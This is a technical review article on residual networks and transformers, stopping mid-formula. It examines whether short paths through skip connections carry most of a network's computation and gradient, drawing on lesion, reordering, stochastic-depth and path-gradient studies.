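# Effective path length in residual networks and transformers: do short paths do most of the work?

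## Residual networks as collections of paths

A residual network is a neural network in which each unit computes a correction to its input and adds it back. *Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2015) introduced the design for classifying images, and it is now standard in large language models too. Because a signal can bypass any unit, it can travel from input to output through all of the units, a few, or none. Researchers disagree about how much the long paths matter, and so about the effective depth of a network with a hundred layers.

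### Blocks and skip connections

A plain deep network, such as the 2014 image classifier VGG, is a stack of layers, each of which transforms the previous layer's output. With three layers and an input y₀, its output is f₃(f₂(f₁(y₀))). Plain networks become harder to train as they get deeper. On ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, He and colleagues measured an error rate of 27.94% for a plain network of 18 layers and 28.54% for one of 34. The deeper network also did worse on its own training images, so overfitting was not the cause. This was puzzling because the extra layers could in principle have copied their input unchanged, which would have matched the shallower network's performance.

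The remedy was to make copying the default. A residual block computes a function of its input and adds the result to that input:

yᵢ = yᵢ₋₁ + fᵢ(yᵢ₋₁)

yᵢ₋₁ is the input to the i-th block, and fᵢ is the function the block has learned. In an image network, fᵢ is a few convolutions (small filters applied across the whole image) with normalisation and a simple nonlinearity between them. The skip connection carries yᵢ₋₁ past fᵢ unchanged. If changing the input wouldn't help, training only has to push fᵢ towards zero. Skip connections reduced the 34-layer network's error to 25.03% without adding parameters, but left the 18-layer network's error almost unchanged at 27.88%.

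Applying the equation repeatedly shows that the final state equals the input plus the outputs of all the blocks. In *Identity Mappings in Deep Residual Networks*, He, Zhang and colleagues (2016) contrasted this sum with a plain network, which (ignoring nonlinearities) multiplies its input by one matrix after another. The sum is exact only if nothing alters the signal on the skip connection. The original block did alter it, by applying a nonlinearity after the addition, and the 2016 design moved that nonlinearity inside the block. Altering the signal can also hurt accuracy. When He, Zhang and colleagues halved both the skip signal and the block output throughout a 110-layer network, its error on CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten classes, rose from 6.61% to 12.35%.

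### Transformers as residual networks

The transformer, the architecture behind current language models, is also a residual network. It splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words), turns each token into a vector called an embedding, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. Each layer has two residual blocks. The attention block moves information between token positions, using several attention heads in parallel. The MLP (multilayer perceptron) block, also called a feed-forward network, then transforms the vector at each position separately.

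*Attention Is All You Need* (2017), which introduced the transformer, placed a skip connection around each of these blocks but normalised the sum after every addition. Modern models instead normalise the input of each block, as *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) notes. This leaves the running sum unchanged. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this sum the residual stream. Every block reads from it and adds to it. After the last layer, an unembedding matrix converts the stream into logits, the scores for each possible next token before they become probabilities. Because the unembedding is linear, the logits are also a sum, leaving aside a final normalisation, with one term from the original embedding and one from each attention head and MLP block.

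Some recent models no longer use the plain sum. *Attention Residuals* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) replaces it with a weighted mixture of earlier outputs, using learned weights that depend on the input. Kimi K3, a 2.8-trillion-parameter model, uses this method, according to Kimi (2026). *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes models that keep several residual streams side by side and mix them between blocks. A signal in these models can still go through or around each block, but it is multiplied by learned factors along the way. In a standard residual network, these factors all equal 1.

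### Unrolling the network

Take a network of three blocks and substitute the block equation into itself:

y₃ = y₂ + f₃(y₂)

y₃ = [y₁ + f₂(y₁)] + f₃(y₁ + f₂(y₁))

y₃ = [y₀ + f₁(y₀) + f₂(y₀ + f₁(y₀))] + f₃(y₀ + f₁(y₀) + f₂(y₀ + f₁(y₀)))

Veit, Wilber and Belongie (2016), in *Residual Networks Behave Like Ensembles of Relatively Shallow Networks*, drew the last line as a tree, which they called the unraveled view. In this tree, f₁ appears four times, f₂ twice and f₃ once, and all copies of a block share the same weights. A path either goes through or skips each block, so three blocks give 2³ = 8 paths. A binary code can label each path, with 1 for each block it enters and 0 for each block it skips.

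| Path length | Paths | Codes | Number |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | skips every block | 000 | 1 |
| 1 | f₁ only; f₂ only; f₃ only | 100, 010, 001 | 3 |
| 2 | f₁ then f₂; f₁ then f₃; f₂ then f₃ | 110, 101, 011 | 3 |
| 3 | f₁, f₂ and f₃ | 111 | 1 |

A plain three-layer network has only the path in the bottom row. A transformer layer has two blocks and therefore four paths: around both blocks, through attention only, through the MLP only, and through both. *How Do Deep Networks Encode and Selectively Use Information?* (2026) sorts transformer computation into the same four kinds.

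If the blocks were linear, each path would be one term in an algebraic expansion. The product (1 + f₃)(1 + f₂)(1 + f₁)y₀ expands into eight terms, and the path with code 101 is the term f₃f₁y₀. Real blocks are nonlinear, so applying f₃ to a sum generally gives a different result from applying it to each part and adding the results. The eight paths therefore do not necessarily correspond to eight quantities that add up to the output.

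### How many paths of each length

The length of a path is the number of blocks it goes through. In a network of n blocks, the number of paths of length k is the number of ways to choose k blocks out of n:

C(n, k) = n! / (k! (n − k)!)

These counts add up to 2ⁿ, so each extra block doubles the number of paths. Path lengths follow a binomial distribution, like the number of heads in n tosses of a fair coin, with mean n/2 and standard deviation √n/2.

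The network that Veit and colleagues studied most closely has 54 blocks and therefore about 1.8 × 10¹⁶ paths. One path goes through every block, 54 go through just one block, and about 1.9 × 10¹⁵ go through 27 blocks. Veit and colleagues calculated that more than 95% of all paths go through 19 to 35 blocks.

This count gives every path the same weight. Effective path length is the typical length when paths are weighted by their contribution, and it can be far from n/2. Suppose, as a simple model, that each block on a path multiplies the path's contribution by a factor r. The paths of length k then contribute C(n, k)rᵏ in total, which after normalization is again a binomial distribution, with mean nr/(1 + r). With 54 blocks and r = 1/4, the mean drops from 27 to 10.8, and most of the contribution comes from a tiny share of the paths.

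Path lengths are easy to misread because "layer" and "block" mean different things in different papers. The 54-block network is usually called a 110-layer ResNet because each block has two convolution layers and there is one more layer at each end. The abstract of the 2016 paper says that most of the gradient comes from paths "10-34 layers deep", while the body gives 5 to 17 modules, which is the same range in blocks. Larger image networks often have three convolution layers per block, so a 200-layer ResNet of this kind has 66 blocks.

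A transformer layer, by contrast, contains two blocks, attention and an MLP. GPT-3, a language model with 96 layers, therefore has 192 blocks. Its average path goes through 96 of them, and more than 95% of its paths go through 82 to 110. Layer counts have not changed much since. Raschka's *Kimi K3 Architecture Notes* gives 93 for Kimi K3. Terminology varies more. Elhage and colleagues use "residual block" for an attention layer and an MLP together, whereas *Multi-Stream Attention Residuals* (2026) counts each of the two as a layer. The safest approach is to count each addition to the residual stream as one block, although an attention block with 12 heads can also count as 12 parallel routes plus the skip connection.

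### What a path contributes

Whether short paths "do most of the work" depends on how work is measured. Studies of path length use three measures, which can give conflicting results for the same network.

One measure is the amount a path adds to the final vector or to the logits. The outputs of individual blocks also add up exactly, but each can combine many paths. The fiftieth block receives a mixture of signals from all 2⁴⁹ routes through the 49 blocks before it, so path length can't be inferred from a large direct contribution by that block to the logits.

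Another measure is the gradient, the rate at which the network's error changes with a small change in an earlier value, which training uses to adjust the weights. As the gradient passes backward along a path, it is multiplied by a block's derivative wherever the path enters a block and by 1 wherever it skips one. For any given input, the full gradient is exactly the sum of these products over all 2ⁿ paths, even when the blocks are nonlinear. Because the gradient measures sensitivity to small changes, a block whose output hardly responds to its input can add a great deal to the result and still pass back almost no gradient.

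The most direct way to measure how much part of a network contributes is to delete it and see how much worse the network performs. Deleting a block removes every path through it, which is half of all paths, and also changes the input to every later block, so it does not isolate the effect of a single path.

Path terms can be large even when deleting a block they pass through has no effect on the result. Suppose a coordinate of the stream starts at 0, block 1 adds 3 to it, and block 2 reads it and adds its negative. The path through block 1 alone has a term of +3, the path through both blocks has a term of −3, and the coordinate ends at 0. Deleting block 1 leaves the result at 0, while deleting block 2 changes it to 3. Similar cancellation may happen in practice. Elhage and colleagues saw hints that some neurons and attention heads clear out information that earlier layers had written. In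 a vision transformer, *How Do Deep Networks Encode and Selectively Use Information?* found that the mixed attention-and-MLP path partly cancelled the others in the model's response to edits of background texture. Where path terms cancel, the sum of their sizes overstates their joint effect.

### In what sense an ensemble

An ensemble combines the predictions of several models, usually by averaging or voting. Combining them helps when the models make different errors. *A Unified Theory of Diversity in Ensemble Learning* (Wood, Mu and colleagues, 2023) restates the classical result that, for squared error and a simple average, the ensemble's error equals the average error of its members minus their average squared distance from the ensemble's prediction. If two members predict 8 and 14 and the truth is 10, their squared errors are 4 and 16, with an average of 10. The ensemble predicts 11,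 so its squared error is 1. The difference of 9 is the average squared distance of the two members' predictions from 11.

In a conventional ensemble, the members are separate models. Kaiming He and colleagues won the 2015 ImageNet competition by combining six residual networks of different depths, and removing one would not have altered the other five. The paths inside a single residual network, however, share blocks. Two paths picked at random from the 54-block network share 13.5 blocks on average, and changing any block alters half of all paths.

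Training also makes the paths depend on each other, because it minimises the error of their combined output and doesn't require any one path to predict well alone. *Joint Training of Deep Ensembles Fails Due to Learner Collusion* (Jeffares, Crabbé and colleagues, 2023) suggests that this may matter. In an ensemble of five small residual networks on ImageNet, accuracy was 68.10% when each network was trained independently and 62.74% when all five were trained on their joint error. Under joint training, the networks shifted their outputs in opposite directions. These shifts cancelled in the average but made the networks look more diverse than they were. Unlike paths, these networks shared no weights, so the comparison is loose.

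Dropout, a training method that switches off random neurons at each step, is a closer precedent. *An empirical analysis of dropout in piecewise linear networks* (2013) treats the result as an ensemble of subnetworks with shared weights. The review *Ensemble deep learning* (2021) calls such cases implicit ensembles and includes stochastic depth, which skips random blocks during training. Both methods train subnetworks to perform without the rest of the model, whereas ordinary training of a residual network runs every block at every step.

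Veit and colleagues accepted that residual networks "are not strict ensembles" and relied on a weaker property, ensemble behavior. In a system with this property, the members do not depend strongly on each other, so performance falls gradually as one removes them. *On residual network depth* (2025) goes further and treats each path as a distinct member of an ensemble.

The 2016 work made two claims, either of which could be true without the other. The first is that a residual network behaves like an ensemble of many paths that do not strongly depend on each other, even though they train together. The second is that the paths that matter in training are short compared with the network's full depth, because long paths carry almost no gradient. *Do ResNets Route?* (2026) still lists the unraveled view as a prominent interpretation of residual networks. Ferrando and colleagues extend it to language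 models and describe a transformer's prediction as the output of an ensemble of shallow networks.

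## Deleting and reordering layers in image networks

The simplest way to test whether a trained network depends on a block is to remove it. Veit and colleagues did this in a series of lesion studies and used the results to argue that residual networks behave like ensembles. Other researchers accepted the results but explained them differently, arguing that the blocks make small successive corrections to a single estimate.

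### Deleting one block

For the main test, Veit and colleagues trained the 54-block network on CIFAR-10 in the standard way. To delete block i, they replaced yᵢ = yᵢ₋₁ + fᵢ(yᵢ₋₁) with yᵢ = yᵢ₋₁ and measured the error on test images without retraining. For comparison, they trained a 15-layer VGG with 128 channels in every layer, so that they could remove any layer and the rest would still fit together.

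Deleting any layer of the VGG network raised its error to about 90%, the rate for random guessing among ten classes. Deleting almost any block of the residual network made no noticeable difference to its error of 6.10%. A 200-layer ResNet with 66 blocks, trained on ImageNet, gave similar results.

The exceptions were the downsampling blocks. Image networks are divided into stages, each with its own resolution and number of channels. The CIFAR-10 network has three stages of 18 blocks, with 16, 32 and 64 channels. The first blocks of the second and third stages halve the height and width of the image and double the number of channels. Their input and output have different shapes, so the skip connection can't copy the input unchanged. Some networks use a learned linear projection, while others average neighbouring pixels and fill the new channels with zeros. When Veit and colleagues deleted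 a downsampling block, they kept its skip connection, but the stage started without the features that fᵢ would have computed. The damage was modest on CIFAR-10 and larger on ImageNet.

Every block lies on exactly half of all paths, so counting paths does not explain this exception. *Deep Pyramidal Residual Networks* (2016) attributes it to the sudden doubling of channels in a single block. The pyramidal design instead adds a few channels at every block. In a repeat of the deletion test, the pyramidal network showed a stronger ensemble effect than the original ResNet.

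Tolerance to deletion also depends on the task. *Training Very Deep Networks* (2015) describes an earlier layer-deletion experiment on highway networks. These forerunners of residual networks use learned gates to control how much each layer changes its input. On MNIST, a simple set of handwritten digits, about 60% of the layers contributed nothing to the result. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, removing any of the first 40 or so layers noticeably hurt performance.

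### Deleting many blocks

To test whether residual networks behave like ensembles, Veit and colleagues deleted between 1 and 20 random blocks at once. The error rose smoothly, reaching about 20% after ten deletions, and performance was severely worse after twenty. They called the drop in performance slight for up to ten deletions, although 20% is more than three times the intact network's error.

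Each deletion halves the number of paths. Ten deletions leave 2⁴⁴ of the original 2⁵⁴, or about one in a thousand (the paper mistakenly gives a factor of roughly 10⁻⁶). Twenty deletions leave 2³⁴, or about 17 billion. An ordinary ensemble that still had 17 billion competent members would perform hardly any worse without the rest, so the number of surviving paths can't be what determines performance.

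Veit and colleagues pointed instead to the lengths of the surviving paths. A path survives only if it avoids every deleted block. After d deletions from a network of n blocks, the surviving paths of length x are those that choose all x of their blocks from the remaining n − d. As a fraction of all paths of that length, they make up

C(n − d, x) / C(n, x)

Deleting ten of 54 blocks leaves 44/54 × 43/53 × 42/52 × 41/51 × 40/50, or about 34%, of the paths of length 5 intact. Long paths disappear much faster than short ones because each extra block on a path may be one of those deleted.

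| Path length | Surviving after 1 deletion | After 10 | After 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 98% | 81% | 63% |
| 5 | 91% | 34% | 9% |
| 11 | 80% | 8% | 0.3% |
| 17 | 69% | 1.5% | 0.005% |
| 27 | 50% | 0.04% | under 0.001% |

Veit and colleagues argued that the error rises slowly because many of the paths with 5 to 17 blocks, which carry most of the gradient, survive ten deletions. The formula supports this only in part. It shows that deletion removes a smaller share of short paths than of long ones, and the sharp loss of paths between ten and twenty deletions is consistent with the severe drop in performance. But after ten deletions, about two thirds of the paths at the short end of the range are gone, along with 92% of those in the middle and nearly all of those at the long end.

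Suppose again that each block on a path multiplies the path's contribution by a fixed factor, and that the weighted average length is 11. Deleting ten blocks then leaves roughly 10% of the total contribution, and deleting twenty leaves roughly 1%. A network that still classifies 80% of images correctly after losing 90% of the total contribution must be highly redundant. This is possible because a classifier picks the class with the highest score, and shrinking all the scores equally doesn't change which is highest. In that case, error rises slowly because the paths produce similar outputs, and the survival of short paths explains little of the effect.

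Alternatively, predictions may rely on even shorter paths than training does. Ten deletions leave 81% of paths of length 1 and 66% of paths of length 2, which would fit a gentle decline much better. Deletion can't show whether they do, because it always removes paths of many lengths at once.

### Changing the order

In the third lesion study, Veit and colleagues kept all the blocks but swapped randomly chosen pairs. They swapped only blocks that work on data of the same shape and left downsampling blocks in place, so every swap took place within a stage. The Kendall tau coefficient measures how closely the new order matches the old one. It is the proportion of pairs of blocks still in their original order minus the proportion now reversed, so it equals 1 for an unchanged network and −1 for a complete reversal.

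Error again rose smoothly as the coefficient fell. This surprised Veit and colleagues, because swapping puts some blocks ahead of the blocks that normally prepare their input features. However, the reordering was fairly mild, since they plotted coefficients from 1.0 down to 0.84, and at 0.84 only 8% of pairs are in reverse order. If the coefficient covers all 54 blocks, a completely random order within each stage would lower it to about 0.70.

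Reordering blocks, unlike deleting them, leaves the number of paths and their lengths unchanged, but a path that went through f₁ and then f₂ now goes through f₂ first. If the blocks were linear, paths of length 0 and 1 would contribute exactly what they did before, and only the longer ones could change. The tolerance for small reorderings therefore suggests that the longer paths contribute little or that their contributions hardly depend on the order of the blocks.

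### Training with missing blocks

Stochastic depth, the training method from Huang, Sun and colleagues (2016), in *Deep Networks with Stochastic Depth*, picks a new random set of blocks to skip for each small batch of images and updates only the others. Block ℓ of L stays active with probability

p_ℓ = 1 − (ℓ/L)(1 − p_L)

Huang and colleagues set p_L, the probability of keeping the last block in a training step, to 0.5. They keep early blocks almost always, reasoning that later blocks need the simple features that early ones extract. In a 54-block network, about 40 blocks are active on average during training. At test time they run every block and multiply its output by p_ℓ, the probability that it was kept in training.

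On CIFAR-10, the method reduced the error of a 110-layer network from 6.41% to 5.25%. A 1,202-layer network did worse than the 110-layer network with ordinary training, with an error of 6.67%, but better with stochastic depth, at 4.91%. On ImageNet, stochastic depth did not improve a 152-layer network, which had an error of 21.98% with it and 21.78% without it after equally long training. Huang and colleagues attributed the improvements to the stronger gradients that reach early layers when the network is shorter, and to the 2ᴸ possible subnetworks acting as an implicit ensemble.

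If ordinary training made paths depend on each other, training with stochastic depth should make a network much more tolerant of deletion. Veit and colleagues repeated their single-block test on a 110-layer network trained with stochastic depth and found only a slight improvement, mostly at the downsampling blocks. They concluded that ordinary residual networks already don't depend on individual layers. But deleting one block had barely raised the ordinary network's error, so there was little room for improvement. Deleting ten or twenty blocks from both networks would have been a more demanding comparison.

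### Small corrections to one estimate

In the ensemble reading, many subnetworks share a block, and the block receives a different input in each of them. Greff, Srivastava and Schmidhuber (2016), in *Highway and Residual Networks learn Unrolled Iterative Estimation*, pointed out that this reading doesn't explain why the block still works. In the usual picture of deep learning, each layer computes a new and more abstract set of features from the previous layer's, so removing a layer should leave the next one with input it can't use.

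Greff and colleagues proposed that each stage of a residual network computes a new set of features. The first block in a stage makes a rough estimate of these features, and the later blocks refine it without changing what each feature represents. On this view, deleting a later block gives the next one a slightly worse version of its usual input. Blocks within a stage can also change places to some extent because they all read and write the same features. Deleting a downsampling block does more damage because that block starts a new set of features.

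They made this precise by treating aᵢᵏ, the value of feature i after block k, as an estimate of Aᵢ, the value the feature is heading towards. If the estimate is unbiased, aᵢᵏ − Aᵢ averages to zero over all images. Subtracting this condition for one block from the same condition for the next shows that each block's correction must also average to zero.

To test the condition, Greff and colleagues passed 5,000 ImageNet validation images through a 50-layer ResNet. In the first three of the four stages, the mean error of the estimates was close to zero, and its spread shrank from block to block. The fourth stage, which has three blocks, systematically underestimated the final values. The result fits the theory but supports it only weakly, because the target values are unknown and the test relied on the network's own intermediate outputs instead. Even a random walk gets closer, on average, to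 its own end point.

Jastrzębski, Arpit and colleagues (2017), in *Residual Connections Encourage Iterative Inference*, gave a more direct argument, based on the loss (the quantity that training minimises). If block j makes a small change Fⱼ to the state hⱼ, the loss L changes by approximately the dot product of Fⱼ with the gradient of the loss. Adding this up from block i to the end gives

L(final state) ≈ L(hᵢ) + Σⱼ Fⱼ(hⱼ) · ∂L/∂hⱼ

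plus terms of second order in the size of the changes. Training lowers the left side, so it should push every dot product below zero. Each block would then act like one step of gradient descent, except that it adjusts the features of a particular image and leaves the network's weights alone.

Jastrzębski and colleagues checked this prediction on four residual networks trained on CIFAR-10. The cosine between a block's output and the gradient was negative on average for every block, and more negative for later blocks. But for the last block of the 110-layer network the cosine was about −0.1, so only about 1% of the output's squared length lies along the gradient.

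They also looked at how the late blocks affect borderline examples, which they defined as images for which a change of less than 10% in probability would switch the prediction between right and wrong. Over the last five blocks of the 110-layer network, overall accuracy hardly changed, but each block corrected a sizeable share of the borderline examples left by the previous one. Running the last block 20 extra times, with its output scaled down to stop the values from exploding, raised accuracy on these examples from 43% to 53%. The test set contained only about 51 of them, so the gain was around five images, and the test loss got worse.

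In two of the four networks, which had no learned projections between stages, the first few blocks changed the state by up to twice its original size, and dropping those blocks was catastrophic. The 110-layer network and a wider one had projections and tolerated the loss of any block much better. Jastrzębski and colleagues concluded that a network has to build new features somewhere, and that the projections do much of this where they exist. The finding also limits what the original lesion study can show, because that study never deleted the skip route at a downsampling block or the convolution before the first block.

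If later blocks all refine the same estimate, they might be able to share one set of weights. Liao and Poggio (2016), in *Bridging the Gaps Between Residual Learning, Recurrent Neural Networks and Visual Cortex*, had reported that a deep residual network with shared weights, which is equivalent to a shallow recurrent network, performed about as well as an ordinary one. Jastrzębski and colleagues found that sharing worked less well in deeper networks. When they used one set of weights for all blocks from the fifth onwards in each stage of a 110-layer network, the values exploded at the start of training and the trained network overfitted. Giving each block its own normalisation settings largely fixed these problems. The error was then 6.62%, compared with 6.99% for an ordinary 38-layer network with about as many parameters and 6.13% for the full 110-layer network, which has three times as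 many. Blocks in a stage therefore seem to do similar but not identical jobs.

### Why the corrections start out small

Part of the explanation is how these networks begin training. Batch normalisation, a standard component of image networks, rescales the values inside a block so that their average size over a batch of images is fixed. In *Batch Normalization Biases Residual Blocks Towards the Identity Function in Deep Networks*, De and Smith (2020) analysed how this rescaling affects a network whose weights are still random.

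Suppose the input has variance 1. Each block normalises its input, so its output also has variance of about 1, however large the running sum is. Random outputs are uncorrelated with the sum, so their variances add up, and the input to block ℓ has variance of about ℓ. After the addition, the block's output accounts for only about 1/(ℓ + 1) of the variance, which is less than 2% for the 54th block. Without normalisation, each block's output would have the same variance as its input, so every block would contribute half the variance and the total would double each time.

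To test whether this shrinking makes deep networks trainable, De and Smith removed batch normalisation and multiplied each block's output by a learned number α. With α starting at 1, networks of 100 and 1,000 layers failed to train. With α starting at 0, the 1,000-layer network reached 94.3% accuracy on CIFAR-10, close to the 94.6% it reached with batch normalisation. When they instead only prevented the explosion, by dividing the sum by √2 after each block, accuracy fell to 88.9% at 100 layers and the 1,000-layer network did not train.

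De and Smith presented this as the missing explanation for the dominance of short paths that Veit and colleagues had observed. The calculation also yields an effective path length. If the blocks are linear and their weights are random and independent, the variances of the paths add up, and passing through block ℓ multiplies a path's variance by 1/ℓ. Weighted by variance, the average path through 54 blocks then has length 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/55, or about 3.6. Without normalisation it would be 27. These figures describe an untrained network, and Jastrzębski and colleagues found that block outputs tended to grow relative to their inputs during training.

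### Telling the two readings apart

Both readings predict that a network will still work after losing one block, get gradually worse as it loses more, tolerate small reorderings and benefit from stochastic depth. The original lesion results therefore can't be used to choose between them. The readings are also compatible, since a network could refine an estimate through many partly redundant paths. Jastrzębski and colleagues allowed that both may contribute to the success of residual networks.

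The path-counting and refinement explanations differ on whether a block's position should matter. Counting paths treats all blocks alike, whereas refinement implies that blocks which start a new set of features matter more. The damage from deleting downsampling blocks, or early blocks in networks without projections, favours refinement.

Vision transformers, which apply the transformer design to patches of an image, offer a cleaner test because they usually keep the same resolution and width throughout. *Understanding Robustness of Transformers for Image Classification* (2021) reports that removing any single block except the first does little harm, and that accuracy declines gradually as more blocks are removed. Larger models tolerated removal better, but models pre-trained on more data tolerated it less well, perhaps because they made fuller use of their layers.

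Jacobs, Fel and colleagues (2025), in *Block-Recurrent Dynamics in ViTs*, grouped the layers of DINOv2, a widely used vision transformer, into phases by the similarity of their outputs. Replacing a layer with one from the same phase preserved accuracy, while using one from a different phase made the model collapse. Refinement within stages predicts this result, even though no change of resolution separates the phases in this model. Vision transformers tolerate reordering much less well when it ignores phases. To make them work with their layers in any order, Freiberger, Kun and colleagues (2024), in *LayerShuffle*, had to train them with randomly ordered layers, which lowered accuracy by about 20%.

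Jacobs and colleagues also trained copies of the 12-layer DINOv2 that apply a few blocks repeatedly, with a separate learned scaling for each repetition. The copy with three distinct blocks scored 83.0% on ImageNet and the copy with two scored 81.2%, against 84.5% for the original. The copies were weaker at labelling every pixel of an image, where the two-block copy scored 39.6 on a standard overlap measure and the original scored 47.5. *One Block, Multiple Depths* (2026) notes that Jacobs and colleagues leave open whether a single block would be enough. Stochastic depth made layers more alike and easier to copy with repeated blocks, which suggests that it encourages refinement as well as independence between paths.

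However, refinement does not imply short paths. The copies of DINOv2 use few distinct blocks but still apply them 12 times in a row. Newton's method for finding √2 shows how a long chain can tolerate losing a step. Each step adds f(y) = 1/y − y/2 to the current estimate y, as a residual block would. Starting from 1, four steps give 1.5, 1.41667, 1.414216 and 1.41421356. Deleting any one step still leaves an answer correct to five decimal places, and reordering the steps changes nothing because they are identical. The accuracy still depends on applying the steps in sequence, since a single step from the starting point only reaches 1.5. Near the answer, the derivative of f is −1, so the gradient along every path has size 1 and only its sign varies. By that measure, the effective path length is half the number of blocks, even though deleting one block barely changes the output.

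## Measuring which path lengths carry the gradient

Deleting a block removes paths of many lengths at once, but researchers can also measure the gradient along one path at a time. Veit and colleagues did this in the trained 54-block network, and the result is their main evidence that the effective paths are short. Later studies have also found that gradients shrink along longer paths. The effective path length calculated from these gradients depends heavily on how researchers add the contributions of billions of paths.

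### Sampling one path at a time

Veit and colleagues first ran a batch of training images forward through the whole network, so that every block received its normal input. In the backward pass, they sent the gradient only through the learned function fᵢ at k randomly chosen blocks, and only through the skip connection at the other 54 − k. The gradient that reached the input had therefore travelled along a single path of length k. They recorded its norm (its overall size) and repeated the measurement 1,000 times for every length, using random batches.

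The gradient norm fell roughly exponentially as the paths got longer. To estimate the total gradient from each path length, Veit and colleagues multiplied the average norm by the number of paths of that length. Almost all of the gradient came from paths of 5 to 17 blocks, which make up 0.45% of all paths. Paths of more than about 20 blocks contributed almost nothing.

Veit et al. (2016) concluded that short paths let residual networks avoid, rather than solve, the vanishing gradient problem, in which gradients shrink as they pass back through many layers. If anything, measuring the gradient at the input overstates the path lengths that matter for training, because the gradient for a later block's weights passes through fewer blocks on its way back.

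### A model with one number

The simple model in which every block on a path multiplies its contribution by a fixed factor reproduces this result. If a is that factor for the gradient's norm, paths of length k carry a share of

C(n, k)aᵏ / (1 + a)ⁿ = C(n, k)pᵏ(1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ, where p = a/(1 + a)

For n = 54 and a = 0.26, p is about 0.206, the mean length np is 11.1 and the standard deviation is 3.0. Paths of 5 to 17 blocks then carry 97% of the total, which closely matches the measurement.

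| Path length | Number of paths | Gradient per path | Share of total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 54 | 0.26 | 0.005% |
| 5 | 3.2 million | 0.0012 | 1.4% |
| 11 | 9.6 × 10¹⁰ | 3.7 × 10⁻⁷ | 13% |
| 17 | 4.7 × 10¹³ | 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 2.0% |
| 27 | 1.9 × 10¹⁵ | 1.6 × 10⁻¹⁶ | 0.0001% |

There are about 20,000 times as many paths of length 27 as of length 11, but each of the longer paths carries less than a billionth as much gradient. The shortest paths also contribute little, because there are so few of them.

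In this model, if a stays the same, doubling the number of blocks doubles the average path length, so 17 blocks is not a ceiling. In contrast, Wu, Shen and van den Hengel (2016), in *Wider or Deeper*, treated effective depth as the number of blocks a gradient can get through before it vanishes, and described much deeper networks as "over-deepened". Their best network had 17 blocks, but with a = 0.26, the average path in a 17-block network would be only 3.5 blocks long.

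The factor *a* also differs between networks. When Wu and colleagues repeated the sampling experiment on ResNets with 101, 110 and 152 layers, long paths again carried much less gradient than short ones. In their own wider, 17-block network, gradients were more similar across path lengths, which suggests that *a* is closer to 1.

Depth itself can lower a, because batch normalisation shrinks the relative contribution of later blocks in an untrained network. De and Smith calculate that paths of 15 or fewer blocks account for 97% of the variance in such a network with 10,000 blocks. Average path length in these networks grows only with the logarithm of depth.

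### Adding gradients that point in different directions

The weakest step in the original experiment is multiplying the average gradient norm by the number of paths. Gradients are vectors, so the sum of two gradients of norm 1 can have any norm from 0 to 2, depending on their directions. The multiplication gives the right total only if all the gradients point the same way.

*The Shattered Gradients Problem* (Balduzzi, Frean and colleagues, 2017) showed that the gradients along different paths through a network with random weights are uncorrelated, so the squares of their norms add, rather than the norms themselves. A hundred paths with gradients of equal norm then produce a total only ten times as large as one path's gradient. In the simple model, this means replacing a with a², which lowers the average path length from 11.1 to 3.4 for a = 0.26. The same measurements of individual paths would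 then imply an effectively much shallower network than Veit and colleagues reported.

Training can make paths reinforce each other or cancel. If every block multiplies a one-dimensional gradient by −0.26, the norms are the same as before, but paths of odd length now have negative gradients. The norms add up to 1.26⁵⁴, or about 260,000, while the actual gradient is 0.74⁵⁴, or about 0.00000009. Almost everything cancels, so ranking path lengths by norm is little help in finding where the remaining gradient comes from. Some cancellation is plausible in real networks, because blocks that correct errors in a running estimate can have negative derivatives, as in the Newton's method example.

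Sampling could also bias the result. If a few blocks have much larger derivatives than the rest, the paths that go through all of them may carry much of the gradient among paths of the same length. A thousand random draws from billions of paths could easily miss these paths, and the error would be worse for longer paths.

Adding up the gradients from all paths of a given length before taking the norm avoids both problems. This doesn't require listing the paths, because the totals can be built up one block at a time. For example, a path of length k through the first ten blocks either skips the tenth block or reaches it with length k − 1 and goes through it.

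In *Transforming Rank*, Everett (2026) grouped paths this way in a residual network of 48 feed-forward blocks, each of which normalises its input as in a modern transformer. Short paths still dominated after accounting for cancellation. The average path length depended only on the strength of the blocks relative to the skip connections, a ratio that plays the same role as *a* in the simple model. A path's weight is multiplied by this ratio for every block the path enters, so small changes in the ratio shifted the distribution considerably. However, the network had random weights, so the result doesn't show how much cancellation happens after training.

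Everett also argued that skip connections preserve gradient directions that would otherwise be lost, because each pass through a block tends to concentrate the gradient in fewer directions. But if nearly all of the gradient skips the blocks, the network behaves like a collection of separate layers and makes little use of composition. According to several theories, block outputs should be divided by the square root of the number of blocks, which favours short paths. Many leading language models don't use this scaling, and Everett suggested that stronger blocks may improve their performance.

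### Training without the long paths

To test whether long paths are needed, Veit and colleagues trained a 54-block network from scratch, using only 23 randomly chosen blocks for each batch. No gradient could travel through more than 23 blocks, and the average path was 11.5 blocks long, close to the middle of the 5-to-17 range. The network's error was 5.96%, compared with 6.10% for one trained with all its blocks, a difference that was not statistically significant. Veit and colleagues took this to confirm that only the effective paths are needed.

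The experiment shows that good training doesn't require gradients to pass through more than 23 blocks at once, but not that good predictions don't need long paths. As with stochastic depth, all 54 blocks are in use at test time, so an image can still pass through all of them. Blocks that refine an estimate in a long chain may each need little gradient from the blocks far above them.

The two sets of path lengths also match less closely than they appear to, because the average of 11.5 counts every path in the 23-block network equally, whereas the range of 5 to 17 comes from weighting paths by their gradients. If a were still 0.26, the weighted average in the 23-block network would be only 4.7. Training may therefore have relied on even shorter paths than intended, unless the blocks learned to pass back more gradient.

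Skipping blocks at random can also improve accuracy, as it did with stochastic depth, so a network trained on 23 blocks at a time might have gained accuracy from the skipping while losing some from the missing long paths. An experiment could separate the two effects by varying the maximum path length while keeping the amount of random skipping fixed.

### Do the paths get longer during training?

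Veit and colleagues measured gradients in a trained network, so their result describes only the end of training. Littwin and Wolf (2016), in *The Loss Surface of Residual Networks*, argued that the effective paths start out short and get longer during training. This would explain how a residual network can be easy to train at first and still benefit from its depth later.

Their argument is theoretical. They wrote the output of a simple residual network as a sum over paths between individual neurons, and related its loss to a spin glass, a physical model of many randomly interacting magnets. In a network of n layers, the weight of paths of length k is proportional to

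C(n − 1, k − 1)βᵏ

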